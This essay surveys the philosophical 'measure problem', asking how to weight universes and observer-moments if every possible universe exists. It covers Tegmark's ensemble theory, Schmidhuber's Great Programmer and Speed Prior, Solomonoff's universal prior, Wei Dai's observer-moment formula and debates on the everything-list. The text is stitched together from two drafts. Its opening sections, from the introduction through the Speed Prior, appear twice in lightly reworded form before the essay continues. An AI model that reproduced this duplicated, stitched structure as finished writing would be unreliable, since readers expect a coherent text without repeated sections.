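# The measure problem: how much each universe, branch or observer-moment counts

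## Why can't every possible universe count equally?

The measure problem is the question of how much each universe should count if every possible universe exists. A measure is a set of weights on universes, on branches within them or on moments of experience. The weights work like probabilities for predicting what comes next or deciding what to do.

We need weights because the collection of possible universes is so large. It includes a universe where you drop a slice of toast and it falls to the floor. It also includes universes with exactly the same past, atom for atom, where the toast floats up to the ceiling, gravity stops, or a rabbit steps out of the wall. Each universe contains a copy of you holding the toast, and no copy can tell from its memories which universe it is in. If all these universes exist, why should you expect the toast to fall?

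Cosmologists also use the term "measure problem" in a narrower sense. Garrett (2011), in *The Observer Class Hypothesis*, describes it as the difficulty of defining probabilities in the infinite volumes of space that would be generated by eternal inflation, a cosmic expansion that never stops everywhere at once.

### Two theories in which everything exists

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He counts a structure as existing mathematically if its axioms do not contradict each other. Some structures are complex enough to contain observers, who will perceive their world as physically real. The theory is attractive because it does not have to explain why some structures exist and others do not. In our world a proton is about 1836 times as heavy as an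 electron, and someone who thinks that only our world exists has to explain why a world with a ratio of 1996 does not. One can still make predictions with Tegmark's theory by summing over all the structures that fit what one has seen so far, giving each equal weight, to find what most of them contain next.

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber reaches a similar picture from a different starting point. He imagines a "Great Programmer" whose computer runs every possible program. It spends every second step on the first program, every second remaining step on the next, and so on, so it eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. The program that does all this is very short, while a program that computes one arbitrary universe and nothing else is usually enormous. Making all the universes therefore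 usually takes less information than making just one.

A discussion on the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, linked the two papers. In January 1998 the cryptographer Wei Dai asked whether it is simpler to assume that the parameters of this universe are random or that an intelligent being chose them, and suggested looking for the shortest program that outputs those parameters. Hal Finney (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, replied that creating all possible universes might be a pretty simple theory too. Another member pointed to Schmidhuber's paper, and Dai (1998), in a message of the same title, remarked that it complemented Tegmark's well, though neither cited the other.

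Later that day, 15 January, Dai invited people to the everything-list, a new list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. In the invitation, *ANNOUNCE* (1998), Dai asked what the set of all possible universes is, and what probability distribution would be reasonable for the universe one is in. Dai also asked why we believe that the future is more random than the past, whether we should expect many observers before we have looked at anything, and how we should predict at all. The list's members soon began to put weights on observer-moments as well as on universes. An observer-moment is one moment of one observer's conscious experience, too short to contain a noticeable change. By June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), Dai was comparing four ways to spread probability over observer-moments. This work later produced a formula with one program for the universe and another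 to find the observer in it.

### Why equal weights fail

Universes can all have the same probability if there are finitely many of them, but not if there are infinitely many, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the universes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has probability p. If p is greater than zero, however small, adding up enough universes takes the total past 1. If p is zero, the total is zero.

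Dai made this point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in April 1999, about observers rather than universes. In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, Dai (1999) allowed that the universe may contain infinitely many observers, but held that one cannot then be equally likely to be any of them, so some must get more weight than others. Dai suggested picking a preferred point, such as the Big Bang, and treating oneself as more likely to be near it. Bostrom (1999), in the same exchange, objected that any choice of point seems equally arbitrary. Dai agreed that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, but replied that the physical constants are too, and that a complete theory of an infinite universe has to include the preferred point just as it includes the constants.

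Taking limits doesn't avoid this problem, because the result depends on the order of counting. If we count the whole numbers in their usual order, the share of evens approaches one half. If we instead list two odds, then an even, then two more odds, then another even, and so on, the share approaches one third, although every number still appears exactly once. Universes, unlike whole numbers, have no customary order to use.

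In late 2000, Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* made the same argument against Tegmark, that infinitely many mathematical structures can't all have equal, non-zero probability. Tegmark had suggested that perhaps only finitely many structures contain observers who could tell them apart. That would allow equal weights, but it is unproven. It also looks doubtful, because universes that run smoothly until year N and then fall apart seem to form an infinite family, with a different universe for every N.

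Counting every universe equally causes problems even in a finite collection, because most possible histories are random noise. Suppose we write a universe's history as a string of bits. The next 100 bits can continue it in 2^100 ways. Call a continuation orderly if some program shorter than 80 bits can produce it from the past. Fewer than 2^80 such programs exist, so fewer than one continuation in a million is orderly, even by this lax standard. Schmidhuber made this argument in 1997 and concluded that in most universes nobody can learn anything from experience. If every continuation counted equally, you should expect everything around you to turn into random noise. Members of the list used the term "white rabbit", after the one in *Alice in Wonderland*, for a milder failure, in which the laws of nature suddenly break down in a world like ours.

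### Weighting by program length

The list's favourite alternative came from the theory of inductive inference, where Ray Solomonoff had developed it in the 1960s. Take a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Now and then the bits happen to form a program that prints something. The universal distribution, also called the universal prior, gives each string the probability that the machine prints it:

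P(s) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print s,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A given program of length |p| turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), because that many coin tosses all have to come out right. Each program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the total from exceeding 1. Many programs print the same string, but the shortest ones dominate the sum, so P(s) is roughly 1/2 to the power of the length of the shortest program for s.

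If the shortest program for one universe is 500 bits long and the shortest for another is 510, the second universe gets 2^(−10), or 1/1024, of the weight of the first. The weights shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, even though there are infinitely many universes. Finney (1998), in *Re: Doomsday Example*, proposed using this distribution for universes, and noted that an extra hundred rocks might make a universe less likely before one has observed anything.

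White-rabbit universes now get much less weight than ours, because their programs must contain our laws plus a clause specifying when those laws fail and what happens instead. Picking out one moment in a million takes about 20 bits, which divides the weight by about a million, and describing the rabbit divides it further. There is one such universe for each of the million moments, so adding up their weights cancels the first factor. But that total is spread over a million moments, so the risk of a rabbit at any one of them stays tiny.

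Russell Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, derives these unequal weights from equal ones. He supposes that all descriptions are infinite strings of bits. A uniform measure does exist on these strings, and it amounts to tossing a fair coin for each bit. If a universe depends only on the first n bits, and the rest can be anything, then a fraction 2^(−n) of all the strings describe it. Simpler universes depend on fewer bits, so a larger fraction of strings describe them and they get more weight.

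An obvious objection is that the weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Someone on the list noted that a machine could have a flying-rabbit universe wired into it, so that a very short program produces flying rabbits. Schmidhuber (1999), in *Re: Turing vs math*, replied that this can create a few exceptions but cannot change the general rule. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes each universe's weight by at most a constant factor. This is true, but there is no limit on how large that factor can be. If two universes differ in program length by 50 bits and the translation program takes 1,000 bits, the choice of machine can still determine which universe gets more weight.

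### What could justify one measure over another?

By 2001 several answers were circulating on the list. In *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, Mazer (2001) set out four options and asked people which they favored. Michiel de Jong, a reader of Schmidhuber's papers, added another.

| Answer | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| No global measure | All possible thoughts exist, and nobody can assign probabilities to future events. Mazer attributed this to James Higgo. |
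| One structure, one vote | Count each distinct structure once, as Tegmark does. |
| A measure forced by deeper assumptions | Show that only one measure fits some more basic principles. Mazer preferred this one. |
| A measure read back from quantum mechanics | Treat the many worlds of quantum theory as a measure on computations, and look for a reason behind it. |
| The universal prior as an approximation | No true measure exists, but the universal prior comes close enough to any candidate. De Jong's addition. |

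Higgo's answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain the toast example. Counting every structure equally has the problem with infinity, and Mazer also questioned why an observer should be ten times more likely to be in a structure with a hundred observers than in one with ten. The rule seems to assume that the realm of mathematics contains exactly one copy of each structure.

De Jong's proposal seems the most attractive, since it promises predictions without any claim about which measure is real. Mazer objected that it can't work for every measure, because a measure that put all the weight on a single string would give predictions nothing like those of the universal prior. De Jong agreed that this was a big problem, and after more thought switched to the view that there is no global measure. He may have given up too early, because the theorem behind his proposal covers every computable measure.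 For each of those, the universal prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the measure gives it, and its predictions converge on the right ones as observations accumulate. That includes Mazer's example, provided that a program can compute the string. The theorem doesn't establish which computable measure, if any, is the right one, or how long the convergence takes. Mazer concluded that the universal prior might be a useful tool for calculation, like renormalisation in physics, without being the foundation of anything.

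Standish thought that the search for a global measure was a mistake. He argued in the thread that the useful question is which universe a given observer is most likely to see. All descriptions count equally, but the observer interprets them, and many will mean the same thing to that observer. The most likely universe is therefore the one with the most descriptions. If the observer works like a universal computer, the result is the universal prior. People differ from Turing machines, though, because all meaningless strings are alike to a person, while to a machine each one is different and maximally complex.

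Mazer granted that this approach could deal with white rabbits. But it doesn't explain why I am this kind of observer, and it needs a rule for which measure each kind of observer should use. Standish conceded that any way of grouping descriptions would work, including ones that produce bizarre measures.

The logician Bruno Marchal also wanted a relative measure, but thought it had to be defined globally, because an observer who is a kind of computation isn't located in a single universe. The Great Programmer's machine runs all possible universes and all possible dreams, and an identical state of mind can occur in many of them. Weighting universes by simplicity might get rid of rabbits that everyone can see, but not the ones that a person merely experiences, because dreaming of a rabbit doesn't break any law of physics. Marchal also reported a reply from Jacques Mallah, another member of the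 list, that conditioning an absolute measure on being a given observer yields a relative one. Marchal basically agreed, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Both camps need a source of weights, but they differ over what the weights apply to.

Mazer's deepest worry applies to all of them. The point of supposing that everything exists was to stop asking "why these laws and not others?", but choosing a measure brings the question back as "why this measure and not another?" Paddy Leahy sharpened this worry in a 2005 message, which Finney (2005) answered in *Re: White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*. Leahy wrote that we can get whatever answer we like by picking the measure, and that people in a visibly complicated universe would find it natural to use measures that give more weight to complexity. If we try to be neutral by considering all measures, we need a measure on the measures, and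 so on without end.

Finney replied that mathematicians had invented the universal distribution as pure mathematics, not to favor our universe. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Solomonoff was trying to justify a preference for simple explanations that people had learned in this universe. Finney made a better point about Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules. Life can support computation and perhaps even evolution, and its laws are far simpler than ours seem to be. So if simplicity determines how much a universe counts, either our laws are simpler than we think or worlds like Life can't produce living observers, a prediction somebody could one day check.

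### Should slow universes count for less?

The universal prior ignores computing time, so a short program gets a large weight even if it takes very long to print anything. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber argued that whoever or whatever computes the universes probably has limited resources, and he proposed the Speed Prior, which also penalises slow programs. Under this prior, all the universes that take longer than time t to compute, by the most efficient method of computing everything, together get a weight proportional to 1/t.

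To sample from the Speed Prior, one tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the machine is allowed 2^i steps. Whenever the program asks for an input bit, one tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the remaining time. Each extra bit therefore halves a program's probability twice, once because the coin has to land the right way, and again because the machine needs twice the initial time allowance, which is half as likely.

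Dai objected to the resulting factor of 4 in December 2000. A fair coin tossed n times somewhere in a universe can produce 2^n sequences, most of which have no description shorter than themselves. The universal prior multiplies the weight of the universe's laws by about 2^(−n) for each sequence, so all the sequences together keep the full weight, since 2^n × 2^(−n) = 1. The Speed Prior multiplies it by about 2^(−2n) for each sequence, so together they keep only 2^n × 2^(−2n) = 2^(−n) of the weight. Ten tosses already remove more than 99.9% of it, and our universe has had many more random events than that.

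That weight goes to universes that only look random. Dai (2000), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, compares two programs with the same physical laws. One reads a fresh bit from its input for every random event. The other gets its bits from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random but isn't. Under the universal prior, the truly random version has more weight, because its many histories add up to full weight and it doesn't need the generator's extra bits. If the generator adds 100 bits, the Speed Prior divides the pseudorandom version's weight by 4^100, or 2^200, once, but it halves the weight of the truly random version at every event. Leaving running time aside, the pseudorandom version therefore has more weight once there are more than 200 events. One could then in principle compute the whole history of the universe from the information in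 a single tea leaf, which Dai took as a sign that something had gone wrong.

Schmidhuber (2000), replying under the same title, did not see it as a flaw. He said that the other priors also give vanishing probability to any truly random universe, and that the Speed Prior only adds that the generator must be fast. Dai answered with the sum above, in which each random universe has a tiny weight but there are so many of them that the two effects cancel. I think Dai's arithmetic is right on that point.

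## Why can't every possible universe count equally?

The measure problem is the question of how much each universe should count if every possible universe exists. A measure is a set of weights on universes, branches within them or moments of experience. People use these weights like probabilities, to predict what comes next or decide what to do.

Universes need weights because the collection of possible universes is so large. In some of them, you drop a slice of toast and it falls to the floor. Others have exactly the same past, atom for atom, but the toast floats up to the ceiling, gravity stops, or a rabbit steps out of the wall. Each of these universes contains a copy of you, and no copy can tell from its memories which universe it is in. Without weights, it is unclear why you should expect the toast to fall.

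Cosmologists use the term "measure problem" more narrowly. Garrett (2011), in *The Observer Class Hypothesis*, describes it as the difficulty of defining probabilities in the infinite volumes of space that would result from eternal inflation, a cosmic expansion that never stops everywhere at once.

### Two theories in which everything exists

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, he counts a structure as existing mathematically if its axioms do not contradict each other. Some structures are complex enough to contain observers, who will perceive their world as physically real. The theory is attractive because it does not have to select which structures are real. In our world a proton is about 1836 times as heavy as an electron, and someone who thinks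 that only our world exists has to explain why a world with a ratio of 1996 does not. Tegmark can still make predictions by summing over all the structures that fit what one has seen so far, with equal weight for each, to find what most of them contain next.

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) reaches a similar picture by imagining a "Great Programmer" whose computer runs every possible program. The computer spends every second step on the first program, every second one of the remaining steps on the next, and so on, so it eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. The program that does all this is very short, while a program that computes only one arbitrary universe is usually enormous. It therefore usually takes less information to specify all the universes than to specify just one.

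The cryptographer Wei Dai connected the two papers on the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists. In January 1998 he asked there whether it is simpler to suppose that this universe's parameters are random or that an intelligent being chose them, and suggested looking for the shortest program that outputs the parameters. Hal Finney (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, replied that creating all possible universes might be a pretty simple theory too. Another member pointed to Schmidhuber's paper, and on 15 January Dai (1998), under the same subject line, remarked that it complemented Tegmark's well, though neither cited the other.

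A few hours later Dai invited people to join the everything-list, a new mailing list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. In the invitation, *ANNOUNCE* (1998), Dai asked what the set of all possible universes is, and what would be a reasonable probability distribution for the universe one is in. Dai also asked why we believe that the future is more random than the past, whether we should expect there to be many observers before we have looked at anything, and how we should predict at all. Members soon began to put weights on observer-moments as well as on universes. An observer-moment is one moment of one observer's conscious experience, too short to contain a noticeable change. By June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), Dai was comparing four ways to spread probability over observer-moments. This work later produced a formula with one program for the universe and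 another to find the observer in it.

### Why equal weights fail

Equal weights can make sense for a finite collection of universes, but not for an infinite one. Suppose there are infinitely many universes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has the same probability p. These probabilities must add up to 1. If p is greater than zero, however small, the total passes 1 after enough universes are added. If p is zero, the total is zero.

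Dai made the same argument about observers, rather than universes, in an April 1999 exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, Dai (1999) allowed that the universe may contain infinitely many observers, but argued that one cannot then be equally likely to be any of them, so some must get more weight than others. Dai suggested picking a preferred point, such as the Big Bang, and treating oneself as more likely to be near it. Bostrom (1999) objected that any choice of point seems equally arbitrary. Dai agreed that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, but replied that the physical constants are too, and that a complete theory of an infinite universe has to include the preferred point just as it includes the constants.

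Taking limits doesn't avoid this problem, because the result depends on the order of counting. Half of all whole numbers are even if they are counted in the usual order. But if they are listed as two odds, then an even, then two more odds, then another even, and so on, the share of evens approaches one third, although every number still appears exactly once. Universes have no customary order that would settle which share to use.

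Schmidhuber makes the same argument against Tegmark in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (late 2000), pointing out that nobody can give equal, non-zero probability to infinitely many mathematical structures. Tegmark had suggested that perhaps only finitely many structures contain observers who could tell them apart. That would allow equal weights, but it is unproven. Universes that run smoothly until year N and then fall apart, with a different universe for every N, already seem to form an infinite family.

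Counting universes equally causes trouble even in a finite collection, because most possible histories are noise. If a universe's history is written as a string of bits, there are 2^100 possibilities for the next 100 bits. A continuation counts as orderly if some program shorter than 80 bits can produce it from the past. Fewer than 2^80 such programs exist, so fewer than one continuation in a million is orderly, even by this lax standard. Schmidhuber made this kind of count in 1997 and concluded that in most universes nobody can learn anything from experience. If every continuation counted equally, you should expect everything to turn into noise. Members of the list used the term "white rabbit", after the one in *Alice in Wonderland*, for a milder failure in which the laws of nature suddenly break down in a world like ours.

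### Weighting by program length

The list's favourite alternative came from the theory of inductive inference, where Ray Solomonoff had developed it in the 1960s. Take a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Now and then the bits happen to form a program that prints something. The universal distribution, also called the universal prior, gives each string the probability that the machine prints it:

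P(s) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print s,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A given program turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), because that many coin tosses all have to come out right. Each program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the total from exceeding 1. Many programs print the same string, but the shortest ones dominate the sum, so P(s) is roughly 1/2 to the power of the length of the shortest program for s.

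Suppose the shortest program for one universe is 500 bits long, and the shortest for another is 510. The second gets 2^(−10), or 1/1024, of the weight of the first. There are infinitely many universes, but the weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Finney proposed this distribution for universes in *Re: Doomsday Example* (1998), and noted that an extra hundred rocks might make a universe less likely before one has observed anything.

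A white-rabbit universe now gets much less weight than ours, because its program needs our laws plus a clause that specifies when they fail and what happens instead. Picking out one moment in a million takes about 20 bits, which divides the weight by about a million, and describing the rabbit reduces it further. There are a million such universes, one for each moment, and adding their weights together cancels the factor of a million. But that total is spread over a million moments, so the chance of a rabbit appearing at any one of them stays tiny.

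Equal weights can even produce these unequal ones. Russell Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, supposes that all descriptions are infinite strings of bits. A uniform measure does exist on such strings, and is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each bit. If a universe depends only on the first n bits, a fraction 2^(−n) of all strings describe it. Simpler universes depend on fewer bits, so more strings describe them and they get more weight.

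An obvious complaint is that the weights depend on which machine runs the programs. Someone on the list pointed out that a universal Turing machine could have a flying-rabbit universe wired into it, so that a very short program would produce flying rabbits. Schmidhuber (1999), in *Re: Turing vs math*, replied that this can create a few exceptions but cannot change the general rule. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes each universe's weight by at most a constant factor. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Re: measure problem*, gave the same answer when Tegmark raised a similar complaint. The answer is correct, but the theorem doesn't limit the size of the constant. If the shortest programs for two universes differ by 50 bits and the translation program takes 1,000, the choice of machine can still decide which universe gets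 more weight.

### What could justify one measure over another?

By 2001, several answers were circulating on the list. Jesse Mazer (2001) set out four options in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"* and asked people for their views. Michiel de Jong, another member, added a fifth option.

| Answer | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| No global measure | All possible thoughts exist, and nobody can assign probabilities to future events. Mazer attributed this to James Higgo. |
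| One structure, one vote | Count each distinct structure once, as Tegmark does. |
| A measure forced by deeper assumptions | Show that only one measure fits some more basic principles. Mazer preferred this one. |
| A measure read back from quantum mechanics | Treat the many worlds of quantum theory as a measure on computations, and look for a reason behind it. |
| The universal prior as an approximation | No true measure exists, but the universal prior comes close enough to any candidate. De Jong's addition. |

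Higgo's answer is consistent, but it gives no reason to expect the toast to fall. Giving every structure equal weight runs into the problem with infinity. Mazer also questioned why an observer should be ten times more likely to be in a structure with a hundred observers than in one with ten. The rule seems to assume that the realm of mathematics contains exactly one copy of each structure.

De Jong's proposal sounds the most attractive, since it allows predictions without any claim about which measure is real. Mazer objected that it can't work for every measure. For example, a measure that puts all the weight on a single string would give predictions nothing like those of the universal prior. De Jong agreed that this was a big problem, and after more thought switched to the view that there is no global measure. He may have given up too early, because the theorem behind his proposal covers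 every measure that a computer can calculate. For each of those, the universal prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the measure gives it, and if the observations follow that measure, the predictions converge on the right ones. That includes Mazer's example, provided that a program can compute the string. The theorem doesn't establish which computable measure, if any, is the right one. Mazer concluded that the universal prior might be a useful tool for calculation, like renormalisation in physics, without being the foundation of anything.

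Standish argued in Mazer's thread that nobody needs a global measure, and that the useful question is which universe I am most likely to see, given the observer I am. On his view, every description counts equally, but the observer interprets them, and many will mean the same thing to that observer. The likeliest universe is the one with the most descriptions. If the observer works like a universal computer, the result is the universal prior. Mazer granted that this could deal with white rabbits. But it doesn't explain why I am this kind of observer, and it needs a rule assigning a measure to each kind of observer. Standish conceded that any way of grouping descriptions would do, including ones that produce bizarre measures.

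The logician Bruno Marchal also wanted a relative measure, but thought it needs a global definition because an observer who is a kind of computation doesn't belong to a single universe. The Great Programmer's machine runs all possible universes and all possible dreams, and an identical state of mind can occur in many of them. Weighting universes by simplicity might get rid of rabbits that everyone can see, but not those that a person merely experiences, because someone can dream of a rabbit without any law of physics failing. Marchal also passed on a criticism from Jacques Mallah, another member of the list, that a relative measure follows from an absolute one conditioned on being a given observer. Marchal basically agreed, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Both camps need a source of weights, but they differ over what the weights attach to.

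Mazer's deepest worry applies to all of them. Supposing that everything exists was meant to end the question "why these laws and not others?", but choosing a measure raises a similar one, "why this measure and not another?" In a 2005 message, which Finney (2005) answered in *Re: White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*, Paddy Leahy wrote that we can get whatever answer we like by picking the measure, and that people in a visibly complicated universe would find measures that give more weight to complexity perfectly natural. Trying to be neutral by considering all measures requires a measure on the measures, and so on without end.

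Finney replied that the universal distribution began as pure mathematics and that nobody devised it to suit our universe. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Solomonoff was trying to justify a preference for simple explanations that people had learned in this universe. Finney made a better point about Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules. Life can support computation and perhaps even evolution, and its laws are far simpler than ours seem to be. So if simplicity determines how much each universe counts, we can predict that either our laws are simpler than we think or worlds like Life can't produce living observers, and somebody could one day check that prediction.

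### Should slow universes count for less?

The universal prior ignores computing time, so a short program counts for a lot however slowly it runs. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* argues that whoever computes the universes probably has limited resources, and it proposes the Speed Prior, which also penalises slow programs. Under this prior, all the universes that take longer than time t to compute, by the most efficient method of computing everything, together get weight proportional to 1/t. Random histories are slow to compute. Schmidhuber's *Where does all the randomness come from?* estimates that each new bit of true randomness takes at least twice as long to compute as the entire history before it.

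We can sample from the Speed Prior with a coin. We toss it until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, we allow the machine 2^i steps. Whenever the program needs an input bit, we toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the remaining time. Each extra bit therefore halves the program's probability twice, once because the coin has to land the right way, and again because the machine needs twice the initial time allowance, which is half as likely.

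Dai objected to the resulting factor of 4 in December 2000. If a fair coin is tossed n times somewhere in a universe, the tosses can come out in 2^n ways, and most of these sequences have no description much shorter than themselves. The universal prior multiplies the weight of each sequence by about 2^(−n), so all of them together keep 2^n × 2^(−n) = 1, the full weight of the universe's laws. The Speed Prior multiplies each by about 2^(−2n), so together they keep only 2^n × 2^(−2n) = 2^(−n). Ten tosses are enough to lose more than 99.9% of the weight, and our universe has had far more than ten random events.

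The Speed Prior favours universes that only look random. Dai (2000), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, compares two programs with the same physical laws. One reads a fresh bit from its input for every random event. The other gets its "random" bits from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random but isn't. Under the universal prior, the truly random version has more weight, because its many histories add up to full weight and it has no generator to describe. Under the Speed Prior, a generator that adds 100 bits divides the weight by 4^100, or 2^200, once, while true randomness halves the weight at every event. Leaving running time aside, the pseudorandom version has more weight from the 201st event onwards. One could then in principle compute the whole history of the universe from the information in a single tea leaf. Dai found this conclusion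 too strange to accept.

Schmidhuber (2000) did not see it as a flaw. He said that the other priors also give vanishing probability to any truly random universe, and that the Speed Prior only requires the generator to be fast. Dai answered that although each random universe has a tiny weight, there are so many of them that the two effects cancel under the other priors, and the arithmetic supports him on this.

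Dai then asked why one should measure speed on that kind of computer. Suppose the Great Programmer's machine could duplicate itself whenever it reads a new bit, so that one copy continues with a 0 and the other with a 1. It would compute all the random histories without slowing down. It would also satisfy Schmidhuber's rule about time, and the conclusion about pseudorandomness would no longer follow. Schmidhuber refused to allow such a machine. He wrote that duplicating forever leads to uncountable sets, and that he saw no evidence that anyone needs those to explain the world.

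Schmidhuber did offer ways to test the Speed Prior. If it is right, there should be a hidden pattern in the timing of beta decay, a form of radioactivity that physicists regard as truly random. He suggested that nobody has found one because nobody has looked systematically. In a later piece for Serious Science, he added that large-scale quantum computers will not work well because they would use too many computational resources. Finding a pattern in beta decay would strongly support him, but a failed search would be much weaker evidence against him, since he also allowed that the pattern might be very hard to detect. Unless such a pattern is found, the choice between the two priors depends on which computer one takes as basic. A little over a year later, Dai was arguing that the choice is a matter of what one cares about.

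## Can program length give each observer-moment a weight?

The universal prior and the Speed Prior assign weights to whole universes. To know what to expect, a person also needs weights for experiences, because one universe can contain many observers or none. In January 1999, Dai asked the everything-list how copying affects the weight of an experience.

In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) imagined a computer running an artificial mind. If a second computer independently runs the same program with the same inputs, the experience should get twice the measure. In a variant, the second computer only copies the first one's state after every operation. If consciousness depends on computation, the measure should stay the same, because there is still only one computation. If it depends on information, the measure should double, because two copies of the mind's state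 exist at every moment.

One member of the list replied that the number of copies makes no difference as long as the program runs at all. Dai objected that if everything exists, this view would give every experience the same measure, which is possible only if there are finitely many experiences.

Dai leaned towards information, because nobody had formally defined what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. That spring, Bostrom described a row of memory chips, each holding the state of a simulated mind at one step of a ten-second run. The row contains every state in the run, but none causes the next, so Bostrom presumed that the row would not be conscious. Dai replied that even one chip on its own could give rise to a conscious experience.

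### Finding a mind as well as making it

If minds are patterns of information, they are easy to produce. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and never stops needs only about 100 bits. Every pattern of bits is some number in binary, so this program eventually prints a complete description of your brain at this moment. If an observer-moment got the full weight of every program that produces it, short programs like this would supply most of its weight, and you should conclude that you live in a list of numbers. Finney pointed out that the Great Programmer's machine has a similar problem. The program that runs all programs is very short, so it has a large weight, but its output includes every flying rabbit.

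One could exclude programs that make more than one universe. But this would require defining "one universe", perhaps as a single connected spacetime, and Finney thought that complicated the theory too much. He preferred a proposal by Dai, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 21 January 1999, a week after the copying question. Dai suggested that a universe's contribution to a mind should depend on both how hard it is to make the universe and how hard it is to find the mind there.

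Suppose a program of n bits generates a universe. Another program, of m bits, takes that universe as its input and prints a description of one observer-moment and nothing else. The universe then contributes

2^(−n) × 2^(−m) = 2^(−(n+m))

to the measure of that observer-moment. Adding up the contributions from all universes, and from all the ways of finding the observer-moment in each, gives its total measure. Two programs run one after the other amount to one longer program that prints the observer-moment, so this is the universal distribution again, applied to observer-moments instead of universes. Schmidhuber defended his own theory with the same accounting. He wrote that the binary digits of pi contain the beginnings of all universes, but that picking one universe out of them takes extra bits, which we have to count.

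Finney (1999) tried this on the counting program in *Information content of the brain*. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, had estimated that recording every molecule in a brain would take about 2 × 10^27 bits. At 100 brain states per second for 70 years, a whole life comes to roughly 10^39 bits. The counting program eventually prints this life, but the life's position in the list is the same number that encodes it, so specifying where to look takes as many bits as writing the life out directly.

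### How long is a brain's address?

In a universe like ours, the program that finds an observer-moment can be much shorter than the description it prints. It needs a place, a time, and instructions for reading neural activity out of the raw physics. In 2005, Finney estimated that fewer than 1,000 bits would be enough in a universe about as large as the one we can see, and that about 300 of them would pick out a brain-sized piece of space.

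The figure of 300 is about right. The visible universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and a brain takes up about 0.0013 cubic metres, so there are about 3 × 10^83 brain-sized places, and numbering them takes 277 bits. The 14 billion years since the Big Bang contain about 4 × 10^18 tenths of a second, which adds 62 bits. The place and time therefore take about 340 bits, which leaves 660, or about 80 characters of text, to explain how to recognise neurons and record their activity. This seems optimistic, but it barely affects Finney's comparison.

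Suppose the program for our universe is 500 bits long, and finding the observer-moment takes another 1,000 bits. The universe then contributes 2^(−1,500) to the observer-moment's weight. Finney guessed that describing an observer-moment takes at least gigabytes. A program that directly writes out a one-gigabyte description, which is 8 billion bits, contributes 2^(−8,000,000,000). The universe contributes more by a factor of 2^7,999,998,500, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. Even if reading the neurons took a million bits instead of 660, this factor would still have about 2.4 billion digits.

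Simulating a brain without its universe doesn't shorten the program much. The program would still have to supply the brain's sensory input, which Finney put at about 10^18 bits for a 70-year life. On these figures, most of your measure comes from universes in which you have a real body and a real past. But the short address assumes that the universe has a single history. If every quantum outcome occurs in its own branch, the address also has to pick out the branch, and Finney could not see how to keep it short.

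### Minds in water, crystals and sofas

Dai's formula also offers an answer to an old objection to the idea that minds are computations. Finney described a vat of water as big as his brain. In the time a neuron takes to fire, billions of molecules collide in each neuron-sized region. By picking out a few of these collisions, we can find a pattern that exactly matches the firing of Finney's neurons, so the water seems to be thinking his thoughts. But the program that selects the collisions would have to contain something like a full simulation of his brain, so under the formula the water contributes almost nothing. The vibrating atoms of a crystal also match any mind if we choose the right ones, but the program that chooses them has to contain the whole observer-moment.

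Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, argued that Dai could not avoid the difficulty by appealing to information, because "contains the right information" is as hard to define as "runs the right computation". Both require a rule for matching physical states to the states of a program. Mallah tried allowing only the simplest match, measured by program length. Finney had once proposed something similar and knew of two objections. Whether a thing is conscious would depend on a quantity that no program can compute, and also on the choice of universal Turing machine. One could therefore "cook the books" by choosing a machine on which even a trivial system seems to perform complex calculations.

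Dai thought that a computational theory of consciousness could do without a definition of running a computation. His formula doesn't sort systems into conscious and unconscious ones, but measures how much each contributes to a given mind. Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, explained what this achieves. Three claims all seem true, but they conflict:

- Which program a physical system is running is a matter of interpretation.
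- Running the right program creates a conscious being.
- Whether a conscious being exists is an objective fact.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. The roboticist Hans Moravec denied that there is an objective fact about which objects contain minds. In his view, a sofa contains Einstein's mind, from some points of view, as much as Einstein's brain did. Finney preferred to deny that all interpretations are equally good, because a short program can read Einstein's thoughts from his brain, while reading them from a sofa would take an enormous one.

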